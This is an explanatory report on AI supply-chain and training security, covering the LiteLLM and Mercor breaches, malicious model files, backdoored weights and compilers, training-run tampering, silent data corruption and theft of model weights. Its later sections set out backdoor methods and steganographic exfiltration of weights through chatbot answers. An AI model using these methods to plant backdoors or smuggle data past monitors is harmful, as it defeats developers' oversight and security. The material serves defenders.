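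LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated release process. In its *Security Update* (2026), the company said it believed the attack on its package began there. On 24 March the attackers bypassed the release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The project's source code on GitHub was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malicious code.

PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to raise the alarm, after the malware severely disrupted his computer. Less disruptive malware would probably have stayed available for longer.

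Even so, many machines had installed it. Build systems download packages automatically, and some projects included LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, which give remote access to servers. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone entered its systems, but it is a good reason to check. An attacker with one stolen cloud key might be able to copy an AI developer's dataset or checkpoint, even if the malicious package never ran on the training cluster.

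### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can contain code as well as data. The best known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, which PyTorch has long used for models and checkpoints. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions look up a Python function by name and call it, because complicated objects can't be rebuilt from numbers alone. By default, the format doesn't restrict which function is called, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands. Those commands run as soon as someone loads the file.

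In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, that exploited this feature. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reports that such files were still appearing in early 2025, despite new safeguards.

Keras, another machine-learning library, has a similar weakness. Its Lambda layers let a developer put a short custom function inside a model, and the model file stores that function as code. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode to stop such code from running when the file is loaded. However, Keras also accepted files in the older format and loaded them without this protection, so an attacker could use that format to run code even on a fully updated machine.

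The cleanest solution is a file format that contains no executable code. Safetensors, developed at Hugging Face, contains only a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The software that reads the file could still have an ordinary bug. PyTorch also offers a restricted way of loading pickle files that accepts only approved functions and types. Neither approach protects someone who runs the separate Python files that come with some models with unusual designs.

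Scanners can check files still in the older formats. A typical scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions on a list of known dangerous ones. It will miss a dangerous function that isn't on the list, and it may fail on a file packaged in an unexpected way. A damaged file can still do harm, because Python runs pickle instructions in order as it reads them. A malicious command near the start can run before the loader reaches the damage and reports an error.

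IT departments have had a similar problem for decades with office documents that contain macros. The usual precaution, opening an untrusted file on an isolated machine that holds no valuable credentials, also works for model files.

### Altered weights

A model in a safe file format can still behave maliciously, because someone may have planted a backdoor through its training data (see the previous section) or changed the finished weights directly. Engineers can't read a model's weights to find malicious behaviour the way they can read a program's source code or, more slowly, reverse-engineer its compiled version. The backdoor detectors described earlier also struggle with large models.

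Even careful testing can miss the problem if the user later compresses the model. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that quantisation triggers the unwanted behaviour. A user who tests the full-precision version and then quantises it will deploy weights they have not tested.

The evidence for the threat from altered model weights comes mostly from academic experiments, whereas the malicious uploads found on Hugging Face carried ordinary malware. Perhaps criminals don't bother to alter weights because they can make money sooner from stolen passwords. Some altered models may also be in circulation unrecognised. A frontier developer is less exposed than most companies because it trains its main model itself, but it may still use outside models to filter or rewrite training data, and a compromised one could influence what the main model learns.

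### Data contractors and the Mercor breach

Developers pay contractors to write example answers, compare answers and label data. A few contract writers could produce enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and they would submit those examples through an approved channel.

The best-documented breach of a data contractor involved theft from Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In an update of 1 April, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) listed Mercor as the first victim of the March attacks to confirm a breach.

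Mercor has confirmed the connection to LiteLLM. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts in June, the company said that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. The intruder therefore still had access days after PyPI had removed the package. (The notice calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, perhaps confusing it with Trivy.)

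How much the intruder took is less clear. Mercor (2026) published its findings only in general terms. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, published samples and claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data. *Mercor Data Breach*, a web page by the law firm Hausfeld, gives a more detailed breakdown from a legal complaint over the breach.

| Material | Mercor's account | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
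| Experts' personal records | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million people | About 211 GB of candidate records, some with Social Security numbers |
| Video and identity checks | No separate figure | About 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents |
| Source code and internal systems | No separate figure | About 939 GB |
| Customers' datasets and projects | "Very limited" impact on customer information | Unconfirmed reports of exposure |

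The claimed amounts add up to about 4.15 TB, close to the gang's total, but they don't independently confirm the gang's claim because the complaint took them from public reports. Mercor's wording is compatible with a large breach, since 1% of five million people is 50,000.

Mercor says customers were largely unaffected because many of them run their projects on their own platforms. It gave each customer findings about that customer's information, but its public statement doesn't identify any customers, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular developer lost a training dataset.

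Meta paused its work with Mercor and opened an investigation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

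By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS, the plaintiffs say the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes what it calls speculative claims. If the intruder did get such screenshots, some might show customers' tasks even when contractors worked on the customer's own platform.

Stolen training tasks could show a rival what a developer is trying to teach its models, and how. The interview videos and identity documents could help someone impersonate an expert and get hired to write training data.

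Public accounts of the Mercor breach describe copying and give no sign that the intruder altered training data. However, someone with a week's access to a contractor's systems might be able to change answers or labels, and the customer could have trouble noticing. Provenance records showing when each batch arrived would at least let the customer withdraw everything delivered during the breach.

### Pinned versions and software inventories

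A project that pins its dependencies names the exact version of each package it uses instead of accepting the newest. This worked in March for LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs. The image used pinned dependencies, and LiteLLM says that customers running it were unaffected.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, this time replacing the official image as well. The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for 104 minutes. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or around 237,000 in 104 minutes, so perhaps four-fifths of downloads in that time were of other versions. Pinning is a likely reason. The estimate is rough, because downloads vary over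 the day and the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have avoided both attacks. But waiting delays urgent security fixes, and it depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. The person who found it in March had installed the package.

A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every component in a system, including the indirect ones. It can't prevent a bad installation, but it can quickly show who has one. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that searched customers' build logs for the two malicious versions. A complete inventory would have made that search much easier. The inventory has to record past versions as well as current ones, because a machine could have installed a malicious version and replaced it the same afternoon. The malware might already have stolen the machine's credentials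 by then, so the owner would still have to change them.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check that a file was signed by the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack. It also limited publishing to one account, which it tied to a particular laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In the week of the October attack, the team had temporarily widened release permissions so that two engineers could ship daily bug fixes.

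The October attacker had the GitHub credentials of three LiteLLM engineers. The attacker used the first set, from one of the organisation's two owners, to switch off a protection on the code and change the automated release procedure. The second set was used to approve the release and the third to delete records of it. The altered procedure took its source code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen, and produced signed packages containing malware.

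A valid signature on those packages would have correctly shown that they came from LiteLLM's release system. A stricter check might have caught the attack, because the build record for the Docker image listed the lookalike repository as its source. Comparing the package with the official source code would also have caught it, since the malware wasn't in that version's source. LiteLLM had compared its earlier releases with their source after the March attack.

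The attack began with a file that LiteLLM accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but, as Martin reports, didn't revoke the key, and the attacker used it in October. The tool's logs apparently contained GitHub credentials, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes included a user's credential in text that LiteLLM recorded. Aqua had also left exposed credentials working before the March attack. Revoking exposed credentials immediately is standard security advice, and it might have prevented both attacks.

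About four and a half hours after the malicious upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release.

A signature on a model, like one on a package, can show that the file came from a named developer and that nobody has swapped it for another. The signature will still be valid if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Comparison with the source would have exposed the October malware, but it is much harder for a model. An outsider would need the training data, the code and enough computing power to rerun the training, and even then small differences in arithmetic might produce slightly different weights.

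Signatures are probably most useful for a developer's own checkpoints. When a run restarts after a failure, the developer mainly needs to know that the file is the one it saved, and a signature can establish that if the attacker hasn't obtained the signing key.

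## Tampering with the training run

An attacker with write access to the training machines can change the order in which the model receives clean data, the formula that measures its errors, or a saved checkpoint, without needing poisoned documents or a malicious package. Such access is much harder to get than the ability to comment on a public web page, but it gives far more direct control over the weights.

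An intruder with access to a training run might halt it, make the model slightly worse, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour set off by a specific trigger. Developers will notice a halt, but they may miss a small loss of quality because they never know exactly how good the model would otherwise have been. A backdoor may not show at all until someone uses the trigger.

### What an attacker could change in one step

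Training repeats one short sequence of operations many thousands of times.

| Part of the step | What happens | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | A sampler picks the next examples | Which examples arrive together, and in what order |
| Forward pass | The compiled model makes its predictions | The compiled code |
| Loss | A formula scores the predictions; in reinforcement learning, a reward program scores the answers | The formula or the reward program |
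| Gradient | Each machine calculates how to adjust the weights | The values on one machine |
| Exchange | The machines average their gradients | One machine's contribution, or whether it answers at all |
| Weight update | The optimiser applies the average | The step size or the optimiser's running averages |
| Checkpoint | The software saves its state | The saved weights, optimiser state or random seeds |

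Stopping the run takes the least skill, since one unresponsive machine holds up all the others. A machine can also send a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so averaging the machines' results spreads it to every copy of the model, usually reaching most of the weights within a step or two.

Steering the model through the exchange is harder, because averaging divides each machine's gradient by the number of machines. An attacker on one of 1,000 machines who wants to shift the average by *d* must add 1,000*d* to that machine's gradient. Developers usually cap the size of the averaged gradient, which limits how far one step can move the weights but doesn't stop a small push repeated over many steps.

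An attacker who changes the loss code can plant a backdoor while the stored dataset stays clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, cite an attack of this kind by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who needed no knowledge of the training data. In general, such code can make a triggered copy of each example as it arrives and minimise

*L* = *L*_task + *λ* *L*_backdoor

where the second term measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer to the triggered copy, and *λ* sets how much that counts. Screening the documents would find nothing. A tampered reward program could have a similar effect in reinforcement learning by giving a high score to a chosen behaviour whenever the trigger is present.

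The optimiser state is a less obvious target. In a simple optimiser it holds a running total of recent updates, *v*, called momentum:

*v*_new = *μv* − *ηg*,  *w*_new = *w* + *v*_new

Here *g* is the averaged gradient, *η* is the step size, and *μ* is a number a little below 1. Suppose an attacker adds *δ* to *v* in a checkpoint and leaves the weights alone. After the restart, this moves the weights by *μδ* in the first step, *μ*²*δ* in the second, and so on, for a total of *μδ*/(1 − *μ*). If *μ* is 0.9, the total is nine times *δ*, although later gradients would probably undo some of it. Large models generally use a more elaborate optimiser called Adam. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adam takes up six times as much accelerator memory as the weights, so an integrity check that covered only the weights would probably leave out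 most of the checkpoint.

The most direct method is to edit the weights. Clifford and her colleagues also mention an experiment in which Hong and colleagues wrote a backdoor into a model's weights by hand, and a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that some such backdoors are computationally infeasible to detect, even for someone who can inspect the weights.

### Attacks through data order

Changing only the order of the data seems harmless, since the model receives the same examples either way. But each gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier batches have already moved. Over one pass through the data, starting from weights *w*₀, the result is approximately

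*w*_end ≈ *w*₀ − *η* Σⱼ ∇*L*ⱼ(*w*₀) + *η*² Σⱼ Σₖ ∇²*L*ⱼ(*w*₀) ∇*L*ₖ(*w*₀)

where *L*ⱼ is the error on batch *j*, and *k* runs over the batches that came before *j*. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum isn't, and an attacker can choose an order that makes it work against the training.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, did this without access to the target model. They trained a small stand-in model on the same batches, ranked the examples by how badly it handled them, and used that ranking to order the target's training data, for example with the easiest first. They reordered whole batches in one version and regrouped individual examples in another, so that a batch might contain only easy ones. The ranges below cover four such orders.

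| Task and model | Test accuracy without attack | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 classes (ResNet-18) | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (ResNet-50) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| News articles by topic (small text classifier) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The last column overstates how well the image models did under attack. It gives their best accuracy, which they reached during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting examples. Once the attack began, they did little better than guessing. An attack confined to the tenth pass, using one of the milder reorderings, still left the model three percentage points less accurate at the hundredth pass.

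They also planted backdoors using only unaltered images. For each malicious batch, they searched for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled the gradient that images containing the trigger would have produced. The weight update was then nearly the same as if they had poisoned the data. With a flag-like trigger covering 30% of the image, the backdoor worked on about 91% of test images when the attacker could inspect the model, and about 68% without that access. Results varied widely between target classes. A second trigger, nine white lines that altered just as much of the image, worked at most about 34% of the time.

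These were small classifiers that went through their data many times. Large language models usually go through most of their pretraining text only once, so an attacker would have to rank the text before training instead of during a first pass. The text classifier also withstood the reordering of whole batches. The attack shows that data order matters, but its effect on a large language model remains uncertain.

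Defending against data-ordering attacks looks fairly easy by comparison. If the sampler derives its order from a recorded random seed, anyone with the seed and the list of documents can work out which examples each batch should have contained and compare them with a log. The log has to record what reached the accelerators, because Shumailov and colleagues point out that the malicious code could be below the sampler, in the operating system, the disk or the storage software.

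### Backdoors from the compiler

A compiler turns the developer's description of a model into code for a particular chip. In Clifford and colleagues' experiment, a malicious version of the widely used compiler TVM inserted a backdoor, extra operations that looked for a trigger in the input and replaced the model's output when they found it. In text, the trigger could be a particular spacing between successive uses of the word "and" that never occurs in Wikipedia. A passage with that spacing got past a harmful-content filter that would otherwise have caught it. The backdoor worked every time and never affected clean inputs. Retraining the model wouldn't remove the backdoor, because it isn't in the weights and the compiler would add it again.

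Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time, and because computers round numbers, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In ordinary models, the researchers measured differences below a millionth, too small to change any of the sampled predictions. They then built models with an internal layer that magnified the difference. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors did not flag the models. After compilation, the trigger activated the backdoor on 100% of the inputs that contained it, across six models and three official compilers.

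For 31 of 100 popular public models, the same team found inputs on which compilation changed the model's prediction, with no attacker involved. The team started from inputs on which the model's two leading answers were almost tied, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

Both teams attacked the compilation of finished models for use. Clifford and her colleagues note that compilation for training can be attacked too, but they didn't test it. These attacks are a reason for developers to test the compiled model that will run, as well as the version that came out of training.

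### How sabotage can pass for a breakdown

Large runs break down so often that one more failure is unremarkable. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, on up to 16,384 accelerators, stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. That is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight accelerators per server. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer figure of 2.3 for a Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, so each server had become perhaps 40% less likely to cause an interruption. The larger job still had more interruptions in total, about nine a day against fewer than eight, because it used more servers. Salpekar and his colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators.

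Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the newer job, but the symptom often doesn't reveal the cause. Wan and colleagues traced three kinds of failure in ByteDance's largest jobs, those with more than 2,000 accelerators, over one month:

| Symptom | Caused by infrastructure | Caused by the developer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 |
| Program accesses memory it shouldn't | 21 | 41 |
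| NaN values | 3 | 1 |

A saboteur's edit to a training script would probably be classified as a programmer's mistake. Engineers change the code all the time, so the edit would be one of many. Over three months, ByteDance's staff restarted training jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data. One job on 1,000 accelerators was launched 28 times in ten days.

Operators also have good reason not to investigate every failure. ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines and restarts the job before anyone knows which machine was at fault. This helped keep a three-month job on 9,600 accelerators productive up to 97% of the time. The same practice would also help a saboteur, because the run may resume before anyone learns what caused the failure.

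All the attacks described above took place in experiments. Guo and Tomlinson list sabotage by insiders among the threats to AI data centres but give no example. The Meta and ByteDance failure counts can't show whether such sabotage has happened, because neither has a category for deliberate interference.

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is the natural fault that most resembles careful tampering. Some chips have manufacturing defects that appear only at certain temperatures or loads, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that training can stress hardware enough to expose defects that factory tests miss.

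*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's newer training job, numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

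Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They paired each with a healthy machine, ran identical training on both, and fixed the order of the arithmetic so that only a hardware fault could make the results differ. Even in the worst step on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was about 5% of the gradient's size. Over longer pretraining runs, the loss stayed close to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. Fine-tuning mostly went well, but the loss spiked on a few machines, and in some cases the weights were ruined.

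This suggests that a little random noise would be a poor way to sabotage a model, because training tolerates a lot of it. Small errors that all push in the same direction would probably do more damage. The experiment also shows that a normal loss curve is weak evidence that the weights match those an untampered run would have produced.

The cloud provider screens each new machine with stress tests of its chips and network links, then a short training job with known correct answers. It repeats the tests when a customer returns the machine. But the provider has no access to the machine during a training run, which can last months, and some faulty machines passed their first tests and failed only after use in training. The faults are also intermittent. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one such fault.

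Researchers are therefore trying to catch errors while training continues. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults do the most lasting damage in the calculations that determine which earlier words a model attends to. Repeating those calculations, along with two lighter safeguards, slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) checks for suspicious weight updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. Both teams used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their methods would also catch clumsy tampering, but an attacker who knows what the detector checks for can keep each change small enough to pass.

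### Checks on files, code and statistics

A cryptographic hash can confirm that a checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer saved it, and the check takes little longer than reading the file. The hash must cover the optimiser state and the random seeds as well as the weights, and it should be stored somewhere the storage administrators can't write to. The hash can't show that the state was correct when the software saved it.

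Faster recovery methods may bypass a check on stored files. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, a group of accelerators that restarts after a failure copies the current state directly from other accelerators. The developer would need to verify that transfer too.

Signing code helps here only if the signature covers the compiler, the reward programs and the settings file that holds the step size, as well as the main training script. The main drawback is the time reviewers must spend, because engineers often change the code during a run. The LiteLLM attacker used stolen accounts to get malicious code approved, so a second reviewer helps only if the attacker doesn't also control that reviewer's account. Signing the compiler wouldn't have stopped Chen and colleagues' attack, because their compilers were genuine.

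Statistical monitoring has low overhead and is good at finding stalled machines. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their monitoring tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. The tool collects less than a megabyte of data per accelerator. But statistical monitoring doesn't explain the faults it locates, and a backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged may not affect any of the statistics.

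### Replaying the training

The strongest check for tampering is to repeat the calculation on trusted machines. If the results match, the original machines followed the recorded code, data and seeds. The check would not detect data that was already poisoned, since the replay uses the same data.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a procedure for auditing a training run. An auditor repeats the whole run and hashes the weights at the same intervals as the original trainer. Each side combines its hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single hash covers every checkpoint. If the two final hashes differ, the parties compare the hashes that produced them, level by level, to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A third party then reruns only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. For a run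 with 523 checkpoints, the search takes about ten comparisons.

Repeating everything roughly doubles the computing bill. A developer could instead replay a random share *f* of the steps. If the attacker altered *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Replaying 1% of steps would catch an attacker who altered 80 of them about 55% of the time, but one who altered five only about 5% of the time. In the data-order experiments, three to five malicious batches were usually enough to create a backdoor, so replaying a small sample of steps is a better defence against prolonged interference than against brief interference. The developer also needs the exact state before each replayed step. ByteDance can save this state at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, though keeping every copy for a later audit would take an enormous amount of storage.

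Rounding is the bigger obstacle. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format can't represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. Accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two honest runs can differ slightly after one step and further after each later one. Their hashes would then not match, even though neither run was tampered with.

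Engineers can force the order to be the same. Meta does this when it tests single servers for silent corruption, by switching off several optimisations that speed up training. ByteDance sometimes rolls a production job back a few steps after an engineering change and checks that the loss curve matches bit for bit, so exact agreement is possible in production too. Keeping the order the same is harder on a cluster that changes during the run. Salpekar and colleagues' system continues without failed machines, so the amount of data in each step varies. An auditor would need a record of which machines contributed to every step.

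*TAO* (2025) accepts results that fall within a small calculated margin for each operation, rather than requiring an exact match. This lets different chips check one another's results at normal speed, and the method was robust in the paper's attack tests. However, it was designed to verify neural-network calculations in general, and the small permitted differences could add up over a long training run. It is still unclear how much an attacker could do by exploiting the margin at every step.

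## Theft of model weights

A training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of its value ends up in the model's weights, one very large file. Anyone who copies it can use the model without the data, code or cluster that produced it.

Developers can encrypt model weights in storage, but accelerators have to decrypt them to run the model. A readable copy therefore exists in the facility whenever the model is running, although chip designers are trying to confine that copy to the accelerator.

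A developer cannot cancel a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief can run the model on other hardware for as long as it stays useful, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a model's weights are public. The same would be true of a stolen copy. The developer would also be unable to see how people used it. Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it could detect that activity partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

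The main thing in the defender's favour is the size of the file.

### How long the copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A training checkpoint is several times larger, but a thief who only wants to use the model can leave the optimiser state behind. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying the weights takes

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 16,000 seconds

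or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 185 days.

A model's size helps protect it from theft only if the developer limits how fast data can leave its systems. The trillion-weight model's two terabytes are far more than most stolen databases, but thieves may already have moved that much. The gang that claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data would have needed an average of about 50 megabits per second over the week or so that the intruder had access. At that speed, copying the trillion-weight model would take under four days.

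An egress cap limits how much data can leave a data centre over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Most security measures work against particular methods of attack, but a cap also works against methods the defender doesn't know about, provided the data has to leave over the network and the attacker can't switch the cap off.

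A slow theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. If the chance of detection is *p* on each day and the theft takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability

*P* = (1 − *p*)ᵀ

The table applies this to the trillion-weight model. The middle row assumes that the thief can compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size and send them at 1 megabit per second.

| Time needed | Success if daily detection is 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
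|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 hours (1 gigabit per second) | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 11.6 days (1 megabit, compressed 16 times) | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 185 days (1 megabit, uncompressed) | 83% | 16% | practically zero |

With a 1% daily chance of detection, compressing the weights raises the thief's chance of success from 16% to 89%. In the first column, where the defender almost never notices anything, the egress cap helps little because even half a year isn't long enough to catch the thief. An egress cap and good monitoring are each much weaker without the other.

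### How far a thief can compress a model

Quantisation often shrinks a model to a half or a quarter of its original size. Developers can't compress it much further because they need it to work well straight away, but a thief can, by accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file only had to record which entry to use for each group. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To repair the model, they trained it on ordinary text and example answers.

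The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would score about 25%. AQLM is a leading compression method for models that have to run efficiently.

| Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair | MMLU score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | none | 56.5 | n/a |
| 2.03 | about 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
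| 1.15 | about 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.58 | about 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |

The repair used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original model's training text. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance, which slightly overstates it. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, and the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by about half on ordinary web text. The compressed copy would probably still be very valuable to a thief.

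The evidence for larger models is weaker. Compressing Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, to about 1.5 bits per weight cut its MMLU score from 70.5 to 48.5. The researchers repaired that model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller one, so more tokens might have recovered more of the score. At about 3 bits per weight, their method did no better than AQLM.

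The paper also suggests that a thief could compress Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model, by a factor of 160, because the average difference between the original and compressed weights stayed very small. But a small average error doesn't guarantee that the model still works, and the team lacked the resources for a full evaluation. In another model family, Pythia, the error fell steadily as the models got larger, so frontier models may well be easier to compress than small ones. Still, nobody has shown that a large model remains useful at anything like 160-fold compression. The best-supported figure so far is about 14-fold, on a small model.

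### Hiding weights in a model's answers

A thief who sends two terabytes to an unfamiliar address is likely to attract attention. Brown and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who already controls the servers that answer users' requests. The attacker creates many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive, a technique called steganography. In text, for example, the choice between two equally natural words can carry one hidden bit.

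Their estimate of the time required, in days, is

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *E* is the number of bits sent to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The paper calls *c* the compression ratio, but it has to be the fraction of the file that remains after compression. A 32-fold reduction means *c* = 1/32, which is the value the researchers use.

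They assume a model about the size attributed to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output. Their formula then gives these times:

| What the average user receives each day | Time to steal the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | about 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
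| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image per user speeds up the theft by a factor of 51, more than the compression does. Adding video to a chatbot may speed up theft far more than any advance in compression would. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that generate images, sound and video, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

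These time estimates are rough, and most of the assumptions behind them favour the thief. The 200,000 accounts are an upper limit, equal to 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. With 2,000 accounts, the theft would take 100 times longer in every case. The researchers call 32-fold compression extreme, though they report that models keep some of their performance at that level. Their exam tests stopped at about 28-fold, where the small model's score fell by eight points. They also assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection regardless of how active the thief is, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Compressing the weights on the victim's own servers would take computation that somebody might notice, although the servers' normal load varies enough to hide some of it.

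*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that defenders also check whether outgoing text is what the model would have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours and, in RAND's terms, to move a facility from SL3, which should stop criminal gangs, to SL4, which should stop most state operations.

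### What an egress cap costs the developer

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public proposal for a cap on outbound data. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Under the proposal, a developer would keep its most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, so even an intruder who controlled all the software could not exceed the limit.

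The draft sets no figure for the cap. Each organisation would choose one based on its model's size and how long it wants a theft to take. A defender who wants a theft of the trillion-weight model to take 185 days, and believes thieves can compress it 16-fold, has to lower the cap from 1 megabit per second to 62.5 kilobits per second.

The developer can stay within such a tight limit by doing more of the work inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's "thinking tokens", the reasoning it writes before an answer, and combining the results of many experiments before sending them out. These measures should suit the user they mainly have in mind, a laboratory that devotes its best model to internal AI research. The network around the enclaves would have no outside connections.

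A public chatbot is much harder to fit under such a cap. Brown and colleagues estimate that each user receives ten pages of text per day. At that rate, 100 million users would receive about three terabytes daily, more than the entire trillion-weight model, and the service would need about 280 megabits per second. A thief who somehow used all of that capacity could take the uncompressed model in 16 hours. A cap of 1 megabit per second would support only 360,000 users.

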